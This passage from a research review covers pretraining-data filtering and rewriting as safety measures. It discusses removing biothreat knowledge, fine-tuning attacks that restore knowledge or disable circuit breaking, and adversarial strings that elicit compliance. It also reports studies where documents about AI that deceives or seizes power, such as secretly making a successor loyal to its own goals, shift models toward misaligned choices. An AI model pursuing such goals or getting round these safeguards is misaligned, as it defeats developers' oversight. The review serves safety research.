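Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should be judged by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. A ranking of documents is of little use after the run it describes, partly because a document that taught an old model something may add nothing to a new one. They propose using the ranking to look for a general property of influential documents, such as their structure or subject, and turning that property into a rule for selecting data. Researchers would then train on a new corpus with the rule and compare the result with selection methods that need less compute to choose data. Each method would get the same total compute, including any used to find the rule. If attribution repeatedly does worse than simple classifiers under these conditions, Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted.

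This standard would settle many of the disputes above, because it does not depend on whether a passage states a fact or merely helps a model guess it. However, Matlin and colleagues report no experiment, and the toxicity study does not meet the standard either, because it tested its selection on the same text the selection was drawn from and did not compare it with a lightweight token classifier at equal compute.

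Developers can skip attribution and instead test candidate rules directly, or keep the documents that are suitably hard for a small model to predict. Attribution may still be affordable enough to compete with these methods. Computing gradients for all 550 billion tokens with a 160-million-parameter model would cost about $1,000 at the earlier rates, and estimating the curvature would cost about the same again. Measuring how predictable the same text is would cost about $330. Testing a single rule on a 6.9-billion-parameter model costs $43,000, so attribution would pay for itself if it spared researchers even one such run. This assumes that a small model's scores are a good guide to what a large model learns.

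A second objection is that better pretraining is only one reason to trace behaviour. After an accident, investigators may need to know which data caused it even if nobody plans to train another model. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can improve a model even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Investigators need the explanation to be right, and the best evidence for that still comes from removing the suspected data and retraining.

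## Filtering experiments that remove dangerous knowledge

A research group can afford to retrain a model without a whole subject, though not to retrain it once for every document left out. Researchers choose a subject, such as the parts of virology closest to weapons research, delete the text that teaches it, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on everything.

### The DataComp design

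Two data-selection competitions made this kind of comparison standard. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) fixed the model, the training code and the amount of computation, and let entrants change only the data, whereas most machine-learning contests supply the dataset and have entrants look for better ways to train on it. Each *DataComp* entrant trains the standard model on their own dataset and scores it on the same 38 image tests.

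Entrants select their data from CommonPool, the 12.8 billion captioned images that Hong and colleagues audited. The competition has four tiers, and a model trains on between 12.8 million and 12.8 billion examples, depending on the tier. A run takes between 4 and about 40,000 hours on an A100, the chip that preceded the H100.

The rules fix the number of examples a model sees, but not the size of the dataset. In the top tier, a model goes through a dataset of 6.4 billion images twice and a dataset of 3.2 billion four times, so strict filtering doesn't shorten the training. Strict filtering can improve the model. The organisers' best dataset kept only 1.4 billion images, and a model trained on it correctly classified 79.2% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test. An OpenAI model trained with the same procedure and compute scored 75.5%.

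*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to language models. Its pool has 240 trillion tokens, taken from everything Common Crawl collected before 2023, and it scores each model on 53 tests. The table shows the five tiers and the cost of one run in each, at the H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour used earlier.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens to choose from | H100-hours | Cost of a run |
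|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 469 billion | 26 | $70 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 1.64 trillion | 240 | $660 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 3.18 trillion | 740 | $2,000 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 7.85 trillion | 3,700 | $10,000 |
| 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 15.7 trillion | 7,300 | $20,000 |

In every tier, entrants have about 57 times as many tokens to choose from as the model trains on, so they can discard 98% of the text without repeating any. In the organisers' own runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the details of the filtering classifier made scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, range from 35% to 44%.

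### Measuring the loss of a capability

O'Brien and colleagues followed the same principle when they trained the *Deep Ignorance* models on a version of the DataComp-LM data, but they wanted the filtered model to do worse at something, so researchers have to judge the filter differently.

Filtering experiments now need to score the model on both the forget domain (the knowledge the filter is meant to remove) and the retain domain (the knowledge it should leave intact). A low score in the forget domain means little unless the model still does well in the retain domain, because deleting the entire corpus would also remove the dangerous knowledge.

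Low scores in a removal experiment also need more scrutiny than high ones, because an undertrained model or an unfamiliar question format could lower the score and make the filter look successful. In DataComp, either problem would hurt an entrant. The unfiltered model therefore has to do well enough on the task for its score to have room to fall. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until it answered half the questions on their main test correctly, then used the rest of their compute on filtered versions.

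A quality filter that misses 2% of the junk on the web does little harm, but a model might still learn dangerous knowledge from 2% of the hazardous documents. Unlike with a quality filter, someone may well try to undo the removal. Removal experiments therefore also measure tamper resistance, which is how much further training a model withstands before the knowledge returns.

### Repairing the WMDP test

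*Deep Ignorance* measures dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. Subject experts wrote its 1,273 four-choice questions. They cover what O'Brien and colleagues call biothreat proxy knowledge, which is related to biological weapons but harmless enough to publish. WMDP's makers also collected 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

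Always picking the longest answer on this test scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three large open models the answer choices without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three models chose correctly on 405 of the questions, whereas three independent guessers would all be right on about 20.

They removed those 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" version. The table shows how the models did on each group. The strong and weak filters are the two main versions of the method, explained below.

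| Model | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filters lowered scores by 17 to 24 points on the shortcut questions and by 9 points on the robust ones. If the shortcut questions tested only the ability to spot an odd-looking answer, deleting biology papers should have made little difference to those scores. Picking the plausible answer without seeing the question probably takes some biological knowledge too, so removing the shortcut questions may have discarded real evidence along with the flaws.

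They also built a cloze version of the test, in which the model never sees the four answers together and so can't compare them. For each answer, they measured the average log-probability per token that the model gives it after the question, and they counted the answer with the highest average as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions, because it leaves out 197 that make no sense without the list of options (for example, those with "both A and D" as an answer).

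A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed exam-style text that teaches models how to answer multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues ran the keyword filter over nearly 99,000 additional multiple-choice questions, then trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on the result. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between them.

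### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built the keyword list by using a language model to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from 15,231 of the WMDP papers on proxy subjects. The model then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if papers on the proxy subjects accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers. The filter flags any document with two or more of the remaining terms.

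The list caught 98% of the labelled documents on the target subjects but also flagged many harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained a second filter, based on the open model ModernBERT, to select which flagged documents to delete. Almost all their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in a lecture or a news story. To cover these forms, they used one language model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and another to label about 75,000 web documents.

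The classifier was set to err heavily on the side of deletion. It splits each document into chunks and rejects the whole document if it estimates more than about a 1% chance that any chunk is on the target subject. With a threshold of 50%, the two-stage filter would have removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

The strong filter uses only the keyword list and deletes every document the list flags, which removes 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The weak filter treats pretraining documents the same way but adds the classifier in annealing, where it deletes 4.96%.

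The most compute-intensive set-up used 0.83% of training FLOP. About half of that went on generating extra examples to train the classifier, and this amount need not grow with the corpus. Running the classifier over the flagged pretraining documents took only 0.22% of training FLOP.

### What the filtered models lost

The table gives O'Brien and colleagues' results for each combination of filters. The last column averages scores on MMLU and three tests of everyday reasoning and reading. The paper reports slightly different scores for the same models in different places, so these figures do not match the earlier table exactly.

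| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Robust questions | Cloze test | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords (strong) | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords (weak) | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
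| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

On the cloze test, all the filtered models scored about what guessing would give. On the robust multiple-choice questions they stayed around ten points above it. Correcting for guesses makes the two results easier to compare. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores:

score = k + (1 − k)/4

By this measure, the unfiltered model scores 24% on the robust questions and the strongly filtered one scores 14%. On the cloze test, the unfiltered model scores 15% and the filtered one scores zero. The filter therefore seems to have removed about two fifths of the knowledge according to the robust questions, and all of it according to the cloze test.

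The filtered models seem unable to favour the right answer without seeing the options, but they can still pick it from a list more often than chance. General biology knowledge probably explains much of the difference. A model that understands cells and viruses at school level can rule out an absurd option when it sees all four, and the filter was never meant to remove that understanding. Some shortcuts may also have survived the repair.

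Filtering did no clear damage to scores on the general tests. MMLU fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter, which could be a real loss or ordinary variation between runs. Scores do vary a lot. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the weakly filtered model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one, and removing virology text probably didn't cause that gain.

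O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the best post-training safeguards. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text without changing how it processes other text. Before any tampering, the two methods did about equally well. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did on the cloze test.

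### Resistance to further training

Filtering did much better once the models received more training. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, on the WMDP papers about proxy subjects. This is a demanding test because WMDP's experts wrote some of the test questions from the same collection of papers. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, and the researchers reported that they were more than ten times as resistant as the post-training safeguards.

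Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions. Companies that adopt an open model routinely train it on their own documents, so they could accidentally remove a post-training safeguard such as circuit breaking.

One objection is that 300 million tokens is not much training data. Each run took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to train for 100 steps could probably manage several thousand more. O'Brien and colleagues accept this but reply that the scarce resource is probably good training text, since WMDP's makers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and collecting truly dangerous material would take more expertise.

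That argument is reasonable for an amateur but weaker for a well-funded group. The $200,000 also paid for writing the test questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how the effort of building such a collection relates to how well training on it works.

### Information in the prompt, and false documents

Removing knowledge from a model does not stop it from using that knowledge when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of WMDP papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking interfered with the models' use of the abstract, so it complements filtering. Models with both defenses resisted some other attacks better than models with either alone. No combination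 worked when the researchers trained the model further and then put the abstract in the prompt.

This matters most for models with search tools. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the documents directly, so the model might add little. That seems right for a fact stated on one page, but it is less convincing for a task that requires finding, comparing and interpreting dozens of technical papers, which a novice may be unable to do alone.

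The researchers also tried replacing true information with false. They had a language model write two altered versions of the WMDP papers, one with errors that a layperson would not notice and one that was close to nonsense, full of references to school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the annealing stage, expecting the models being trained to learn the errors.

The false documents didn't help, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy tests. Since false statements cannot teach correct answers, the models probably became familiar with the vocabulary and got better at guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that rewriting papers one at a time gave the models no consistent set of false claims to learn. The higher scores are further evidence that these tests partly measure something other than factual knowledge.

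### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to accept or reject a whole page, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. Rathi and Radford measured this problem using medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the most closely related knowledge to keep. In their corpus of educational web pages, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half the tokens in those were medical. Filtering with it would therefore delete a lot of harmless text and still leave medical text in the pages it kept.

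To filter single tokens, the researchers first had to label them, and people can't label millions of words by hand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They identified 600 medical features in Google's open model Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of these features, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

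Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole corpus would cost too much. Rathi and Radford therefore used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which reads the text in both directions because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. They then tried two ways of filtering the tokens it flagged:

- With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training signal for predicting them. The surrounding text stays coherent, but the model may still learn something from seeing the words in context.
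- With removal, a placeholder also takes the place of each medical token, so the model never sees the word. The cost is text full of gaps.

Researchers compared token and document filtering in models with 521 million parameters, filtering between 3% and 50% of tokens. At every setting, token filtering did less damage to the models' ability in biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

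### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford's most striking claim is that removing medical tokens caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in their largest model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The number comes from a series of unfiltered models of different sizes. As compute C increases, the models' loss L on medical text falls roughly along a power law, which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales:

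L = A × C^(−α)

To measure a filter's effect, the researchers use this line to find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's medical loss. The slowdown is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by that amount.

The largest model took about 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. A 7,000th of that, 5.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, would train a model of only 22 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. So a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without medical tokens predicts medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model 80 times smaller. For document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 330 million parameters.

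The 7,000 figure is probably less certain than the figure of 30 for document filtering. It comes from a point on the line at about one-eighth of the compute that the smallest model in the series, with 61 million parameters, would have taken to train. Unless the researchers also used a smaller model, they had to extend the line beyond their data to reach that point. The point for document filtering is well within the range of the data.

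Large slowdowns can also come from fairly modest differences in loss. Rearranging the power law gives:

slowdown = (filtered loss / unfiltered loss)^(1/α)

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so α is small and the exponent 1/α is large. If α were 0.05, a filtered model with 20% higher loss would have a slowdown of 38, and one with 56% higher loss would have a slowdown of about 7,000. The slowdown describes how well the model predicts medical text, so a value of 7,000 does not mean the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine.

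The filtered models' loss also falls along a line, but a flatter one with a smaller exponent β. The slowdown therefore grows with compute as C^(1 − β/α). If β were half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise the slowdown tenfold. The claim that filtering works better at larger scale is based on this growth. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a large enough model might learn dangerous skills from the few examples a filter misses. They want experiments on models of more than 7 billion parameters.

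### Answers to medical questions

Loss overstates how well token filtering works, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, because the method prevents the model from learning to predict the filtered tokens. They therefore also tested their largest models on medical exam questions. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of questions, one from India and one from the United States. Compared with the unfiltered model, they did slightly worse on biology and about as well on other subjects.

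The models also answered common search-engine questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering reduced the rate of correct answers by a factor that the paper gives as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. Document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly gave contaminated food as the cause, while the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media.

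Rathi and Radford then trained the filtered models on medical text until each predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they did the same with a model treated with RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge of a subject from a finished model by disrupting its internal representations of that subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model to recover, the model with loss masking three times as much, and the model with document filtering 1.5 times as much.

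### Noisy labels

Filters make mistakes, and dangerous subjects are likely to be harder to label than medicine. Rathi and Radford simulated labeling errors by flipping some of their best classifier's labels at random. That classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and flipping one label in 20 would raise the figure to about 15%. Small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective, and further increases mattered less because most of the benefit was already gone.

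They found that a poor classifier can still work if it removes far more than it needs to. Lowering its threshold catches nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, and a model with enough compute can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. However, stricter filters made the models worse at everything for a given amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues accepted the same tradeoff when they set their classifier's threshold near 1%.

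Detailed labels helped but were not essential. Token classifiers trained on sentence or document labels were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. A larger token classifier could also outperform the weak classifier that labelled its training data, but a larger document classifier could not. This is encouraging for subjects with few experts to do the labelling, though the researchers tested these methods only on medicine.

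In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering that started 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. A developer who filters only the annealing data would therefore probably get little of the benefit.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Some researchers worry that a model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject cannot learn to refuse questions about it, because it will not recognise the subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary requests, then testing them on new examples of both. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

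The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering gave the worst result, because the model trained with it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions.

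Rathi and Radford think the model trained with token removal learned to separate words it had seen in training from words it had not, which is easier than judging whether a question is medical. A further test supports this: models trained with token filtering could tell medical text from other text about as well as the unfiltered model, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse every question in the forget domain, but would struggle to make it refuse some questions and answer others.

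### How the two studies compare

The studies have the same basic design but made different choices about what to vary.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|
| Forget domain | Biology related to weapons | Medicine |
| Model sizes | 6.9 billion parameters | 61 million to 1.8 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 80 | 20 |
| What the filter deletes | Whole documents | Whole documents or single tokens |
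| Source of labels | Papers chosen by experts, plus a language model | Features inside a language model |
| Main measure | Test questions | Loss on medical text |
| Rival safeguard | Circuit breaking | RMU |

O'Brien and colleagues worked closer to the real problem, using larger models and a subject related to actual weapons. But they trained only one size of model, so their results can't show how the effect of filtering changes with size. Rathi and Radford can show that trend and separate the effect of selecting individual tokens from the effect of filtering at all. However, they studied only a harmless subject, and most of their models were too small to test with exam questions.

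Rathi and Radford's 2026 paper also partially replicates *Deep Ignorance*. With a different subject, corpus and classifier, document filtering again weakened the model's abilities in the domain targeted for removal and left most other abilities intact. Rathi and Radford cite a similar experiment at Anthropic on chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge.

The replication is much less convincing on tamper resistance. O'Brien and colleagues found document filtering more than ten times as resistant as post-training safeguards, while Rathi and Radford found it only 1.5 times as resistant as RMU. The gap could arise because the two studies compared filtering with different safeguards, or because they measured resistance differently, since a model may learn to predict the style of medical papers long before it can answer questions about them. Rathi and Radford's document filter may also have missed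 more, because most pages in their corpus contain medical sentences. Running both measures on the same filtered model would help explain the gap.

### From test scores to real danger

Neither study measured whether a model could help someone cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, and that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images or carrying out long tasks with tools. They defend multiple-choice questions as a standard measure and a practical one for models without chat training.

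A low score could still be useful evidence, because a model that lacks the facts a dangerous task requires cannot help with it unless someone else supplies them. But the test has to cover the right facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, the keyword list, the test questions and the text for further training all came from the same WMDP collection. Text about a hazard that the collection leaves out could pass through the filter without affecting any of the scores.

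The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model also had less dangerous knowledge to remove than better-trained models of similar size. It scored 53% on WMDP-Bio, while OLMo 2 7B scored 67% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 72%. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their model's shorter training. The same filter might work less well for a model trained on many times as much text, because that model would have more chances to learn from whatever the filter missed.

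Medicine is also an imperfect stand-in because it is much more common than dangerous knowledge. It appears on a large share of educational web pages, so filtering it has a large effect that is easy to measure. A filter for dangerous knowledge would have fewer documents to find, but each one it missed would be a larger share of the total. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford larger models, and they call for tests that work on smaller models and measure a model's abilities as well as its knowledge.

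Rathi and Radford accept that a capable model could learn a dangerous subject from a few examples in its prompt, perhaps supplied by a search tool. They argue that filtering would still help, because a model that has to work out an unfamiliar subject step by step will write a lot of visible reasoning, which gives monitoring software more chances to detect what it is doing. This argument applies to models that a company runs on its own servers, because someone who has downloaded an open model can turn the monitoring off.

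Much dangerous biological knowledge is also useful to doctors and vaccine researchers, so even a perfect filter would remove information they could use. Both papers suggest giving trusted users more access. O'Brien and colleagues would let a filtered model consult a restricted database, while Rathi and Radford would offer a filtered model to the public and a full one to approved users. Rathi and Radford think a developer could create the full version by training the filtered model on the removed text, instead of training a second model from scratch.

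Both studies also concern knowledge, which a model has to get from its training data or another source. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much less well against propensities, such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests, because a model doesn't need rare facts to act on them.

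## Filtering and rewriting experiments that aim at behaviour

A propensity is how a model tends to act, as distinct from what it knows. Two models may both be able to write a threatening letter, but only one will do it when asked. Researchers measure a propensity by putting a model in a situation many times and counting how often it acts a certain way. The count depends heavily on the situation, because a model that normally refuses harmful requests may comply once someone adds examples to the prompt or trains it a little further.

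In experiments on behaviour, researchers can delete harmful text, as they do when removing knowledge. They can also rewrite it, label it, or add new text that shows the behaviour they want.

### Rewriting harmful web pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared these options in language models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the researchers used the higher score, so that few harmful pages would pass as safe. They then tried four changes to the data:

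- Filtering kept only the pages that scored 0.
- Rephrasing had a language model rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm. A page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynching was.
- Refusal data turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and gives a reason.
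- Moral education turned those dialogues into articles of the kind found on educational websites.

All the models then had the same instruction tuning, which included training to refuse harmful requests. Almost every model passed the safety tests after this, so the tests could not distinguish between them. Maini and colleagues then trained each model a little more on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested it again. Such training often weakens refusals, even though it is unrelated to safety. The table shows how many harmful requests the models complied with afterwards, and their average score on nine tests of general ability.

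| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rephrased pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusal data | 25.1% | not given |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Filtering alone made the model comply more often. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. A five-point difference between two training runs could be partly chance, but in a later experiment with the same kind of data, described below, training on safe pages alone also produced the least safe model.

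Most of the improvement came from rephrasing, which lowered compliance by 10.2 points, and from refusal data, which lowered it by another 8.5. Moral education produced the smallest gain in the researchers' own results, 5.1 points, although they credit it with the largest. But they added the changes in one fixed order, and the moral articles cover the same subjects as the refusals, so the articles might have lowered compliance more if they had been added first.

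Labelling the harmful text brought compliance down to 8.4%. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random places in harmful passages, so the model learned to predict the marker wherever text was harmful. During generation, a search procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and, at each step, drops the half most likely to be followed by the marker. A model trained with the marker only during instruction tuning still complied with about 30% of requests, so the association has to form during pretraining. However, the 8.4% figure seems to rely on SafeBeam, and anyone who downloads an open model can generate text without it, so 20.0% is probably more realistic for open models.

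### Starting the changes later

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe and model size to test timing. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens and switched to the rewritten data from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Before the switch, models trained only on safe pages.

With ordinary text generation, the models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest before post-training, and the model that never switched was the least safe. After instruction tuning and the extra maths training, switching at 20% gave the best result. With SafeBeam, using the rewritten data from the start worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant. However, when the researchers searched for strings of characters that would make a model comply, the SafeBeam models that switched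 at 20% or 60% resisted better than the one that used rewritten data throughout.

A model that switches later also sees less rewritten text, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not simply rise with quantity, which suggests that timing matters too. But their error bars appear to cover repeated sampling of a model's answers, not repeated training, so small differences between starting points are not reliable. The poor result for safe-only data is more convincing because it agrees with the earlier experiment.

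It is less clear whether filtering also makes the model lose useful facts. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model trained with rewritten data from the start scored 12.7% and the safe-only model scored 6.0%. Maini and colleagues found almost no difference on the same test between training on all pages (35.2%) and training on safe pages only (34.6%).

### Adding toxic text on purpose

If safe data alone leaves a model worse at handling harm, more harmful data might help. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with toxic language. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on C4, a heavily filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, keeping the amount of clean text constant, and trained two models at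 each step with different random seeds. Each run took at most 192 H100-hours, so all twelve would cost at most about $6,300 at the rental price used earlier.

Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the long list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state. Models have more concepts than dimensions, so the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's overlap by the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other, which is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. For N concepts in M dimensions, the largest overlap cannot be lower than:

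√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)]

In a toy model with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, this limit is 0.43. The actual average was about 0.8, and a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped with others even more. As the researchers added examples of the rare pattern, its overlap fell towards the average. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on very clean text will store it close to unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity will disturb those concepts.

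The OLMo models gave some support to this idea. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic statements from the activity of each attention head, a component that combines information from different words. On average, the classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. But the 4chan model also had more heads that detected toxicity especially well, and these heads matter for the next step.

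The researchers then steered the models by shifting the activity of 30 heads away from the toxic direction during generation. A larger share of 4chan text made the output more toxic without steering, but with steering, toxicity first fell as the share grew and then rose again at the highest shares. The steered models also kept more of their general ability than models detoxified by several other methods, including fine-tuning.

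This helps a company that runs the model on its own servers and can steer every answer. Someone who runs an open model can turn the steering off, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had filtered the data. Further pretraining is only a partial remedy. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the source of one of the tests that Li and colleagues used, found that it made models less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but some prompts could still elicit it.

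### Documents about how AI systems behave

A model may also learn from its training data how an AI is expected to behave. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model told that it is an AI assistant might act the same way. Tice (Geodesic Research), Radmard and colleagues tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Their unfiltered model was the one from *Deep Ignorance* with a new midtraining stage.

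They compared it with three other models. For the filtered model, they deleted documents that mentioned AI or described intelligent non-human characters negatively, which removed 9.3% of pretraining documents, and repeated some of the remaining text to keep the amount of training equal. For the other two, they left the web text unfiltered and added about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. The AI systems in one synthetic set chose a harmful action, while those in the other considered it but chose the responsible one.

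The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model has to design its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, with the two answers in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option would score 50%.

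The documents may have simply taught the models how to answer the test questions. Tice and colleagues generated the documents from 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

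| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the aligned documents clearly extends to questions they were not written for, but the harm from the misaligned documents does not, since the score on the textbook questions stayed at 40%. On the matching questions, the score rose from 45% to 51%, which is what a model with no preference would score. This rise does not show that the model came to favour misaligned actions, and may mean only that it lost a slight preference for aligned ones.

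The textbook questions still closely resemble the questions behind the documents. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets in the same two-choice format, and both draw on texts about AI safety. The model may have learned to recognise the responsible-sounding option in a dilemma about AI without learning to act responsibly during a long task with tools. Tice and colleagues did not test their models on such tasks, because the models are too weak to perform them.

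Both sets of documents are synthetic and cover similar situations, so training on polished text about AI dilemmas cannot alone explain the gap between 9% and 51%. The AI's choice in the documents must account for much of it. However, the researchers had the budget for only one training run per model, and their error bars show variation between question formats, not between runs.

### After post-training, and late in pretraining

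Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with about 150,000 safety examples during instruction tuning. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with aligned documents 9%. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25. The aligned model became slightly worse during post-training. The researchers attribute this to safety examples that dealt with misuse by users and not with AI systems acting against their developers.

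The model trained on misaligned documents ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more of a bad behaviour is easier to correct, as Li and colleagues proposed for toxicity. They also found that misaligned documents could cause a lasting increase in misalignment if they came later in training, so the reversal depends on when the model sees them.

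Aligned documents also worked well when added late in training. The misalignment rate after post-training was 13.2% when they were added throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they were added only in an extra billion tokens at the end, which took about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. By the formula used earlier, training this model on a billion tokens would take about 29 H100-hours, or $80, while the researchers report 20,000 H100-hours for a full run. Writing the documents costs extra, but a non-profit could afford to repeat the late-training version many times.

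Models trained with the aligned documents lost a modest amount of ability on average. Across seven tests, the unfiltered model averaged 49%, the model with aligned documents throughout training averaged 45%, and the models that received them late averaged 47%. Losses on some tests were larger. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66% to 55% when the documents ran throughout, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With one run per model, it is hard to say how much of these losses the documents caused.

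Aligned documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Other work suggests that pretraining data can affect emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned answers in artificial pretraining data from about a third to all of it. On the hardest task, the share of bad behaviour that later spread to other areas rose from about 7% to 15%, while on the easiest it barely changed. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment in which documents written like pretraining text removed the problem by breaking the link between cheating on a task and being bad in general. The aligned documents may have failed because general examples of good AI behaviour are not closely enough related to the specific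 association that causes the spread.

Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, so it remains unknown whether a 25-point gap would survive post-training at a frontier developer.

### Image models trained without unsafe images

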